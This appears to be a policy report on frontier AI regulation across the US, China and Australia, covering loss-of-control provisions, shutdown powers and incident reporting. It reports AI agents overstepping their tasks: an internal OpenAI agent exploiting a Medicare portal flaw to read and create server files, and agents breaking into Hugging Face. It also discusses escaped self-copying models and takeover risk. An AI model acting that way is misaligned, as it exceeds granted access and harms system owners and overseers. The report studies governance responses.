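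The point about fifty sets of rules is a good one, since a developer cannot sensibly train a different model for each state, but it supports a single federal law and has little bearing on how strict that law should be. The argument about China is also serious, but it depends on how much a rule would slow American companies down. A duty to report an escaped model would barely do so, while a long pause in training might. The FBI can investigate a crime after an attack, but it cannot inspect a model beforehand just because the model might be dangerous. Clayton's comparison with banking leaves out that financial regulators can fine a bank or restrict its business if the talks go badly.

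Calling the risk a hoax is the weakest part of the case. Paul Christiano was head of safety at the government's own AI testing agency from 2024 to 2026. In lectures in autumn 2026, he put the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). His estimate is one expert's judgement and could be far too high. But the administration has asked its science advisers to study the control of models, which is hard to reconcile with calling the risk a hoax.

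### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill came from Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. In June 2026 they published a draft of a much larger bill, the Great American AI Act, with almost the same definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53. It would have written CAISI into law with $300 million over three years. They split the draft and introduced the part on catastrophic risk in July as the FRONTIER Act.

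The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Like the state laws, it would require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and would add annual audits. It goes further than any state by having a new under secretary of commerce license "independent verification organizations" and requiring each of the very largest developers to hire one. The verifier could see unredacted records at any time and would judge whether the developer's safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", according to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026).

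Unlike an auditor in Illinois, a licensed verifier would have to decide whether the developer's promises were good enough. The word "acceptable" is still vague, and a verifier that depends on a developer for its fees may be reluctant to fail that developer. The under secretary's oversight is the main protection against that, so the system would be stricter under some administrations than others.

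If the verifier decided that a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the commerce secretary, who could order the developer to suspend or restrict the model's development or deployment. BillTrack50, a service that summarises legislation, describes these as emergency orders. Violations could cost up to $1 million each per day.

This would be the first specific federal power to stop a model, and it would cover training as well as release. The European Commission has no explicit power to halt training. It is unclear when the secretary could use the power, because the text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Suppose a model has copied itself to outside servers but has done nothing harmful yet. An official could argue that a disaster is impending because nobody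 controls the copy, and the developer could reply that nothing suggests it is about to kill 50 people. A court might take weeks to settle the dispute, unless Congress added a clearer test, such as any confirmed escape of a model above a certain capability.

### Preemption in the FRONTIER Act

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois. States could still regulate how people use AI.

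The earlier draft had a similar provision that would have lasted three years, and opponents quickly attacked it. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the minimum standard for state laws into a maximum, and called this a "generational mistake" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing it.

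For catastrophic risk alone, the states might have gained from the exchange. They would have lost some reporting rules, and the country would have gained the power to suspend models, a power no state has. But a commerce secretary who thought the danger was a hoax might never have used that power, and the states could no longer have passed stronger rules.

Trahan changed the bill's approach after the midterm elections. On 19 November she published an outline under which federal law would override only weaker state laws, and she is reworking the bill to include audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and the new text had not appeared by late November. Congress would also need to say who decides whether a state law is stronger. Reporting deadlines are easy to compare because the shorter one is stronger, but a state that required more audits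 would be harder to compare with one that required more detailed reports.

### Shutdown powers and bans

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, a duty that California dropped after the veto of SB 1047. Companies would also have to report incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown. Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day.

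Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but the bill might not have applied to that attack. It covers only systems that a company offers to others, and only incidents outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The testing exception makes some sense, because testers need to provoke bad behaviour without filing a report each time. Congress could keep it for tests that stay contained and remove it once a model reaches an outside system.

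Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed over who should run the safety tests, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, which relies on a Reuters report. A duty of care is more flexible than a list of required documents because it can cover dangers that legislators did not foresee. But it gives developers less guidance, and courts would probably need several cases to settle what counts as reasonable care.

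Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans in September for a permanent ban on superintelligence. Their summary defines it as AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities", or that is capable enough to dominate humans, for example by "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". The first criterion sets a much lower bar than the usual meaning of superintelligence. It might apply to models that companies already sell, depending on which tasks and which humans a court chose for the comparison. The second resembles the definition in the UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and it would be just as hard to prove in advance that a system meets it.

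Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, has proposed a narrower ban. His planned Human Control Over AI Act would prohibit recursive self-improvement until the government approved safeguards, and would create an agency to license frontier models. Regulators could probably enforce this sooner than a ban on superintelligence, because they could check how a laboratory develops its models instead of waiting for a finished system. They would still have to decide how much an AI system can help its developer's engineers before it counts as improving itself.

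| Proposal | Who could stop a model | Main condition | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | In House committees; Trahan revising it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Department of Homeland Security | Covered incident outside testing | In House committee |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | Federal government; body undecided | Model judged unsafe | Under negotiation; no text published by mid-September |
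| Sanders and Casar's ban | Not settled in the published summary | Superintelligence | Announced in September |
| Human Control Over AI Act | New licensing agency | Recursive self-improvement or no licence | Announced in autumn |

### Congress after the midterm elections

None of these proposals had become law by 4 December 2026. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. From January, Thune and Cruz will no longer control the Senate's timetable or its Commerce Committee, which makes the future of their draft uncertain. Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership, wants Congress to pass his bill before the new members arrive. Any bill that does not pass by early January will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

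House members from both parties also started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November, led by George Whitesides, Don Beyer and Moran. It plans to help write bills and study serious AI incidents as they happen, but it is an informal group and, unlike a committee with subpoena power, cannot order a company to give evidence. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, has not ruled out a special committee on AI, though some incoming committee leaders oppose it because they want their own committees to keep handling the subject.

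Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which can delay a vote indefinitely. An AI bill supported by all 56 Democrats would need only four Republicans, but Trump could then veto it. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and, with every member voting, 290 in the House, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks strong rules would struggle to get that much support, but narrower ones might, such as incident reports to Congress, whistleblower protection and shutdown switches. Congress could also attach a measure to a bill that the government needs, such as the annual defence bill. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act became law this way.

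## How China's framework treats loss of control

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, can in practice keep a chatbot off the Chinese market. No US federal body has comparable power over AI models. But the tests Chinese companies must pass deal mainly with political content, discrimination and the rights of individuals. Chinese officials and their advisers discuss loss of control mostly in non-binding guidance.

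### Party direction, rules and standards

China has no comprehensive AI statute. The Communist Party sets priorities, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) and several ministries write administrative rules to carry them out, and expert committees write technical standards that specify how companies can comply. The CAC is also the party's own cyberspace office under a second name, so party direction and regulation are hard to separate. TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, works under the CAC (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*).

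Party leaders have mentioned AI safety only in general terms. In July 2024 the Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks, and asked for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. Neither sets a threshold or describes a particular catastrophe, but ministries treat such statements as instructions.

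The most detailed official discussion of extreme risk is in much lower-ranking documents, the two versions of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework. Lin (2025) reports in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* that research organisations and leading companies helped to draft the second version. That version's acknowledgements include Alibaba and Huawei.

### Loss of control in Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0

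TC260 published Framework 1.0 on 9 September 2024. Its list of ethical risks ends with the possibility that AI will acquire outside resources, copy itself (自我复制), become self-aware (自我意识) and seek power, "attempting to seize control from humans". SESEC, a European standards project, reproduces the committee's own English wording in *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024). The Chinese is a little more cautious because it includes 不排除 ("cannot rule out").

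TC260 did not attach a legal duty to either self-awareness or self-replication. The closest it came was recommending that AI systems in important sectors have emergency controls. Self-replication would be a better trigger for a legal duty than self-awareness, because an inspector can check whether a model has copied its weights to another server, while there is no accepted test for self-awareness.

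TC260 gave loss of control more prominence in Framework 2.0, published on 15 September 2025. It kept the structure of the first version but added a governing principle, 可信应用、防范失控 ("trustworthy application, preventing loss of control"). It also put human control first in a new appendix on trustworthy AI, which recommends that people keep the final decision at critical stages and that developers consider "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations.

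A circuit breaker, like a recall in the EU, could not stop a copy of a model on someone else's computer. This is a particular problem for China, where many leading developers publish their models' weights. TC260 discussed the dangers of open models in Framework 2.0, including that criminals could use them to train malicious ones. It proposed better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to others, a remedy Sheehan and Singer call unsatisfying.

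Neither version makes extinction a separate category of risk. Some Chinese experts have described the second version in stronger language than TC260 did. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the CAC's website that the second version's aims included protecting the "long-term survival of humanity", according to China Daily (2025). Hong Yanqing, a law professor in Beijing, wrote that this version had brought existential risks into policy considerations. He counted AI-made weapons of mass destruction among those risks, although many attacks with such weapons would be catastrophic but not existential.

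The central term also has no settled meaning. 失控 (*shikong*) is the ordinary Chinese word for getting out of control, and Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no definition of it for AI in Chinese literature. The glossary distinguishes a system that stops following rules or human wishes from people losing the ability to manage it. A chatbot that insults a customer fits the first sense, but only the second is close to what the EU Code means by loss of control. A Chinese rule on 失控 would need to specify which sense it covered.

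### Weapons knowledge and risk grading

TC260 had already covered weapons in Framework 1.0. Its wording closely resembles President Biden's Executive Order 14110 from the year before, which the drafters had probably read. Both documents warn of automated cyberattacks and of AI that helps non-experts obtain weapons of mass destruction. The framework also lists missiles.

The second version describes in more detail how this could happen. TC260 refers to 核生化导武器, "nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons", and warns that extremists could learn about them through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents before it answers. One of its remedies is to remove sensitive material on these subjects from training data. The model would then know less, but it could still retrieve the same material from the internet, which is the route TC260 warns about. A developer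 would also need to restrict what the model can look up and test what it does with the results.

The two versions approach grading differently. In Framework 1.0, TC260 recommended that the authorities register AI systems above a threshold of computing and reasoning ability, as well as those in particular industries. The proposal resembles the reporting duty that Biden introduced and British ministers only considered, but it never became a general legal duty in China.

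Framework 2.0 bases its grading on an AI system's level of intelligence and the nature and scale of its application. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* identifies grading as one of the two main changes. TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt the grading to their own field, much as British ministers wanted regulators to interpret the government's five principles.

Grading risk by application, intelligence and scale should work fairly well for a product. A hospital's diagnostic system would score highly on application, and a popular chatbot on scale. An unreleased model with dangerous abilities might score highly only on intelligence, because it has no application or users yet. If a regulator averaged the three scores, the model could appear safer than the chatbot. To prevent this, the regulator would have to treat a very high intelligence score as sufficient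 for a high risk grade.

Neither version of the framework is binding. Sheehan and Singer compare Framework 2.0 to the US NIST AI Risk Management Framework, but expect China to turn its guidance into standards and rules much faster. Four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 released a draft plan for the standards needed to implement it. Ten days after Framework 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a formal standard on risk grading. As of 4 December 2026, no mandatory standard for frontier models seems to have followed.

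### What a chatbot must pass before release

China's binding rules on generative AI come from the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other bodies issued in July 2023. The measures require a security assessment and registration (备案) for any public service with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation" (舆论属性或者社会动员能力). A general-purpose chatbot easily meets this description. The test is whether a service could influence or organise large numbers of people, so even a weak chatbot must register if it has a wide audience. A laboratory does not have to register a far more capable model that it uses only internally.

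Registration is formally a filing, but in practice companies wait for the CAC to accept it before they launch. The agency had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. It can also inspect a provider, ask about its training data and algorithms, and order it to suspend a service. On paper, this gives the CAC more power before release than the EU's AI Office, which receives a developer's report but does not have to approve it.

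The assessment looks for a narrower set of harms than this power would allow. TC260's basic security requirements of February 2024 list 31 risks in five groups:

- content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the political system, but also terrorism and violence
- discrimination
- commercial wrongdoing, such as infringing intellectual property
- violations of individuals' rights, including privacy
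- inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services, such as medical advice

To test a model's answers, the company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. A national standard with largely similar tests replaced the 2024 requirements in November 2025.

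The company might catch a model that explained how to make a nerve agent, because the question could count as promoting terrorism or violence. But it could pass without testing how much the model would help a trained chemist. It also doesn't have to test whether the model can deceive its operators or copy itself, although TC260 advised caution about both abilities in the same 2024 document. The pass rates are also designed for ordinary content. A 1% failure rate may be tolerable for rude answers, since a company can apologise and improve the model, but it is dangerous for questions about culturing a pathogen, because a terrorist can keep asking until the model gives a working method.

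### AI in emergency planning and cybersecurity law

In February 2025, the Communist Party and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued a revised national emergency plan that lists AI safety among the dangers officials must prepare for, alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. This is a more direct instruction than the UK's decision to class AI as a chronic risk. But the plan is general and describes no loss-of-control scenario that a city government could use in an exercise.

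China's legislature also added AI to the Cybersecurity Law in amendments that took effect on 1 January 2026. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. The article gives regulators a statutory basis for further rules, but it does not require developers to test or report anything. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious cybersecurity failures to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million), which is no more of a deterrent to a large company than California's $1 million penalty.

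Chinese legal scholars have published drafts of a comprehensive AI law, but the legislature has not passed one. No Chinese statute or draft statute from 2026 seems to set separate duties for frontier models.

If the escaped model in the earlier examples had belonged to a Shanghai company, the generative AI measures would not have applied, because they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public. The company might still have had to report a cybersecurity incident. Since November 2025, the CAC has required most network operators to report incidents above a certain severity within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to report them within one. The EU Code allows five days. The Chinese duty would probably apply if the copy had damaged systems or data, but if it had only kept running on rented servers, the company could argue that there was no harm to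 report.

Once officials knew that a model had escaped, they could probably make the company stop its tests. Few Chinese companies would refuse a request from the CAC, whatever the statute said. In an emergency, this informal authority may be more useful than a precise legal power that a company can contest for weeks. But officials would first have to learn of the escape and recognise it as serious, and the existing rules prepare them better for prohibited content than for loss of control.

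### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the UK's AI Security Institute, but it has less authority. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI development and safety research network", which describes it more accurately than the English name. Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and other institutions launched it in February 2025, around the Paris AI summit. It represents Chinese researchers in international discussions and helps its members work together. It has no legal power to obtain a model, order a test or delay a release.

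One of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, published evaluations of advanced models for biological and chemical misuse, deception and self-replication in July 2025. Developers can ignore such results unless the CAC or another ministry decides to act on them. CAICT, a government-affiliated research academy that is also a member, wrote in its 2026 blue book, *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* ("AI Safety Governance"), that AI safety was becoming harder to evaluate and that traditional management methods were proving hard to adapt.

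### The dialogue with the United States

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI under Trump's second administration in September 2026, during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it. Later that month, after Xi met Trump in Washington, both governments announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. The White House called the continuing talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said the two sides would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

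A channel between the US and China could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid during a test, Beijing would have little reason to believe that nobody had ordered the attack. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that the researcher Christopher LaRoche raised this kind of case in November. It also quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asked what would count as an incident and who would answer on each side. Trade officials can set up the channel, but it will also need people who can understand how a model escaped.

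Chinese officials seem to have considered these details. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the November China-US AI dialogue will discuss"), from an account linked to the state broadcaster, cites people close to the Chinese negotiators and identifies at least three practical directions for November. The two sides could agree on what counts as a major risk and as a serious loss of control (失控). They could also settle which incidents each must report, how quickly and with what information, and the article raises the question of what should happen if a side fails to report. Finally, they could place AI governance in a broader framework of exchange that gives more countries a voice. A shared definition of loss of control would be useful well beyond the hotline, since Chinese regulators do not have one either.

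On 10 November Bessent said the two sides also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi said they should work together to ensure AI "remains under human control", according to Chinese state media quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither government put this in a written statement, as VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out, so it is hard to know which decisions the leaders meant.

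The Shenzhen meeting does not seem to have been the promised exchange. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri still described the next dialogue as due that month in a commentary for the Chinese magazine Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What the China-US AI dialogue should discuss next"). Taiwan's United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("China-US AI dialogue begins") that the two sides had confirmed it for 27 November. No public account of a meeting on that date seems to have appeared by 4 December, so it is unclear whether the exchange took place.

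### Whether the concern about loss of control is substantive

Sheehan and Singer think Framework 2.0 is mainly for a domestic audience. TC260 released it during China's national cybersecurity week rather than waiting a few days for the UN General Assembly, and the first version had already led to work on domestic standards. If they are right, the passages on loss of control are more likely to reflect what Chinese experts believe and what regulators may later require.

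Influential Chinese scientists have also expressed the concern in their own names. Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan, all of Tsinghua University, co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024), which warns of an "irreversible loss of human control". Weng Chunlu, a doctoral researcher at the Central Party School, which trains senior officials, warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in *从二阶防控到四阶规避* ("From two-stage control to four-stage avoidance", 2025). He argued that policy should plan for worst cases and set safety thresholds in advance. One student's article is weak evidence of what leaders think, but it shows that the idea can circulate inside a party institution.

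There is also good evidence for a diplomatic motive. TC260 wrote in Framework 1.0 that one purpose was to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, and it published both versions in English. The CAC presented the second version as a contribution to international cooperation, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. China signed the Bletchley Declaration and wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. Xinhua reported that China's foreign ministry repeated this position after the September summit. Talking about human control helps China appear responsible, and it places no burden on its developers as long as the documents remain voluntary.

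The argument about information control rests on China's binding AI rules, which Sheehan and Singer attribute mainly, so far, to the aim of controlling politically sensitive content. They also judge that Beijing gives more weight to development than to risk, in practice as well as in speeches, and that Chinese evaluations of frontier risks lag behind American ones.

These motives can coexist. Officials can believe in the danger and still find it useful to raise in diplomacy. The party wants to control what citizens read, so it also has its own reasons to fear AI that nobody can control. Sheehan and Singer note that an AI that escaped human control would also escape the party's control.

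The speed of Chinese rule-making is better evidence of the government's priorities. The CAC published draft rules on labelling AI-generated content in September 2024, and the rules took effect a year later. That same September, TC260 recommended registering the most capable systems, but more than two years later registration is still not required. The delay may be partly technical, because a label is much easier to specify than a test for deception. But registering a large training run requires no such test, so it is more likely that Chinese leaders take loss of control seriously enough to study it but do not yet consider it urgent enough to burden their own developers.

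## Countries between voluntary principles and binding law

Australia, South Korea, Japan, India and Canada all signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, but they have since taken different approaches to regulating AI. South Korea has had a binding AI statute since January 2026, Japan has a statute without fines, and India relies on guidelines. Canada drafted a law with criminal penalties and let it lapse. Australia has changed direction most often. Its government proposed binding rules in 2024, abandoned them in December 2025, and promised new ones in November 2026 after an AI agent broke into a government website.

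### Australia's principles and the 2024 guardrails

The Australian government published eight voluntary AI ethics principles in 2019, including fairness, accountability, and reliability and safety.

In September 2024 the government's industry department published a voluntary safety standard with ten "guardrails" and, on the same day, sought views on a proposal to make a nearly identical set compulsory for high-risk AI. The compulsory set would have required developers to test their models before deployment, monitor them afterwards, make sure people could intervene, keep records, and show that they complied.

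Under Australia's proposal, an AI system could count as high-risk because of its use, as in the EU's risk tiers. Any general-purpose model would also count, because nobody could foresee all the risks it might pose. The EU had already accepted this reasoning but reserves its strictest duties for the most capable models. The department proposed applying all ten guardrails to every general-purpose model, although it asked whether a narrower group would be better. The broad version would have covered a model that could help make a nerve agent, but also burdened small companies whose models posed no unusual danger.

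The breadth of the guardrails gave opponents a good argument. In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, recommended pausing them until officials had checked where existing law fell short. It regarded AI-specific rules as a last resort. This approach is sensible for a biased hiring tool, since discrimination law already covers much of the harm. For frontier models, officials would probably have found a gap quickly, because no Australian law specifically required a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities or report its escape.

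### The National AI Plan and the AI Safety Institute

The Australian government dropped the mandatory guardrails in its National AI Plan of December 2025. The plan dealt mainly with retraining workers, investing in data centres, sharing productivity gains, and criminalising abuses such as deepfakes, according to Canberra Daily's *National AI plan must move fast to protect Australians* (2025). Existing regulators would continue to handle AI in their own fields, roughly as British ministers had chosen in 2023.

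A week before the plan, ministers had announced an Australian AI Safety Institute. Its job, according to the Minister for Industry and Innovation's *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, is to evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and "support timely actions to address potential risks". Like its British counterpart, it was given no power over developers. Alexander Saeri, who researches AI risk at the University of Queensland and MIT, wanted it to have a clear mission focused on frontier risks and enough money for computing resources as well as staff (Information Age's *Bravo Australia to establish AI safety institute*). The Institute was slow to start. On 22 July 2026, the legal researcher Henry Fraser (2026) still described its general manager's appointment as recent.

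Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese changed course that month. In his *AI in Australia's interests*, the government promised a set of Australian Standards for AI. A new Office of AI in his department would draft the standards, and ministers expected to introduce legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*.

Albanese's reasons were mostly economic and political. He wanted AI investment that created jobs in Australia, and he warned against handing national sovereignty and security to "foreign monopolies". Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) adds that the government planned to respond to misuse of AI by extremists, which is one route to catastrophe. But the AI safety priorities that Australian Government ministers published a week later were closer to everyday life. Fraser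 lists online services, privacy, workplace safety, surveillance pricing, and automated decisions by government, none of which concerns weapons or loss of control.

### How an OpenAI agent entered a Medicare portal

By then, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending had already broken into a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not know. The breach happened before dawn on 19 June 2026, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

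The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another agency, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found that the portal's public reporting interface would carry out its instructions without a password. It used this flaw to read parts of the server's program files and settings, list other files, and create a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, deleted anything or kept a way back in.

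ASPI notes that about three weeks earlier, the Department of Home Affairs had warned 104 government bodies that frontier AI was giving them less time to fix weaknesses in their systems. Although the warning was correct, the portal was still vulnerable.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public that staff checked once a day. Staff saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

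The email came 83 days after the breach, and OpenAI may not have known about the breach for the first 54. A rule requiring companies to report incidents within 72 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by almost four weeks, but it would not have shortened those first 54 days. To do that, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents. A report is also of limited use if it goes to an inbox that nobody watches overnight.

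Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI*). The company apologised, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry that it had added monitoring so that staff could stop a training run if a model used the internet in a way it was not supposed to. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a reporting law. They acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

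The direct harm was minor, as Albanese said. The incident matters for larger risks because the agent went beyond its task and attacked a government system, and its developer apparently didn't notice for weeks. The July breach of Hugging Face, also by OpenAI agents, became public much sooner.

### The Rapid Review

The government ordered a Rapid Review of its own arrangements in September. The prime minister's department led it, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, and several other bodies. Services Australia, which had missed the email, also helped to review the response to it.

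On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted them all. It did not publish the findings, and Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the full report showed that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place", a claim that outsiders can't check.

Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes three recommendations that affect developers. In the third, the reviewers ask the government to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would include "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents. A reporting duty of this kind could cover an agent that deceived its operators without breaking into any system. Ministers accepted the recommendation, which committed them only to considering such a duty, but they separately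 announced that they would legislate for one.

The fourth recommendation is to protect companies that report incidents and near misses. It refers to Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict how the government can use information companies disclose about cyberattacks. A company might report a near miss more readily if a regulator could not use the report to fine it.

In the eighth, the reviewers ask officials to consider changing the criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence for a company that does not take reasonable steps to prevent harm by a model it develops. Australia has had a comparable offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm, which is usually difficult when an AI agent acts on its own. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know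 the computer was loaded". The Australian Federal Police had not opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI, and told parliament that it had received no formal report of a crime.

The fourth and eighth recommendations could work against each other. A company that fears prosecution has a reason to say as little as possible, but one with broad protection has less reason to be careful. The parliamentary inquiry later suggested a reasonable compromise, under which regulators could not base a penalty on a compulsory disclosure but could base one on evidence they found through an independent investigation.

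Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, argued for making AI company executives criminally liable, because fines would not deter such rich companies. His point about fines is plausible, but the proposed offence as worded would apply to the company and not necessarily to its executives.

### What Australia has decided and what it has not

On the same day as the recommendations, the government announced that it would legislate for mandatory protections on all frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the six proposed duties:

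- keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment
- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of the models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes

A new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. British MPs recommended this division of work in the same month. Australian ministers do not seem to have proposed a power to delay or withdraw a model.

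The EU has had duties similar to those Australia proposes since August 2025, and California has had them since January 2026, so Albanese exaggerated when he called Australia "a first mover in this space" (The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026)). The Australian plan could still go further than the EU's law in one way. EU duties depend mainly on whether a developer puts a model on the European market, whereas the Australian ones would apply to a company that operates in Australia. If parliament drafts the law that way, the duties could cover an unreleased model in California if its developer sells other products in Sydney, as was the case with OpenAI in June. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether the Medicare incident would have broken the proposed laws.

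Most of the details are undecided. Officials have not defined a frontier AI company or chosen between a test based on compute, capability or revenue. They have not said what counts as a serious risk or a reportable incident, what "rapidly" means, how large the penalties will be, or when the duties will begin. Without a definition of serious risk, a developer could not tell whether the law covered pandemics, faulty medical advice or both. ASPI reported that in early October the government wanted companies to report rogue agents to both the affected organisation and the Australian Signals Directorate. A warning would then not have depended on the affected organisation checking its inbox.

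The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models and investigate incidents.

In October, the Australian Parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence wrote to Albanese that independent experts should work inside leading AI companies and report what they find, and that security agencies should get early access to any model a company trains in Australia (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). Its final report, released in late November, made 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the experts would have "employee-like access" to a company's systems, and that a company training its models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes.

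That last idea is important because most frontier training happens in the United States. A British or American institute might do the testing and share the results with Australia, which would then not need to send its own staff. But this would depend on the American government's willingness to let other countries see the results, and in 2026 the Trump administration temporarily blocked foreign testers from the newest models. The committee heard that export controls and suppliers' decisions can affect Australia's access to AI, even when they come from close allies.

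The government had not introduced a frontier AI bill by 4 December 2026. It expects to publish more details of the standards by the end of the year and plans to bring the bill to parliament in 2027. In early October, ministers had hoped to introduce it before the end of 2026.

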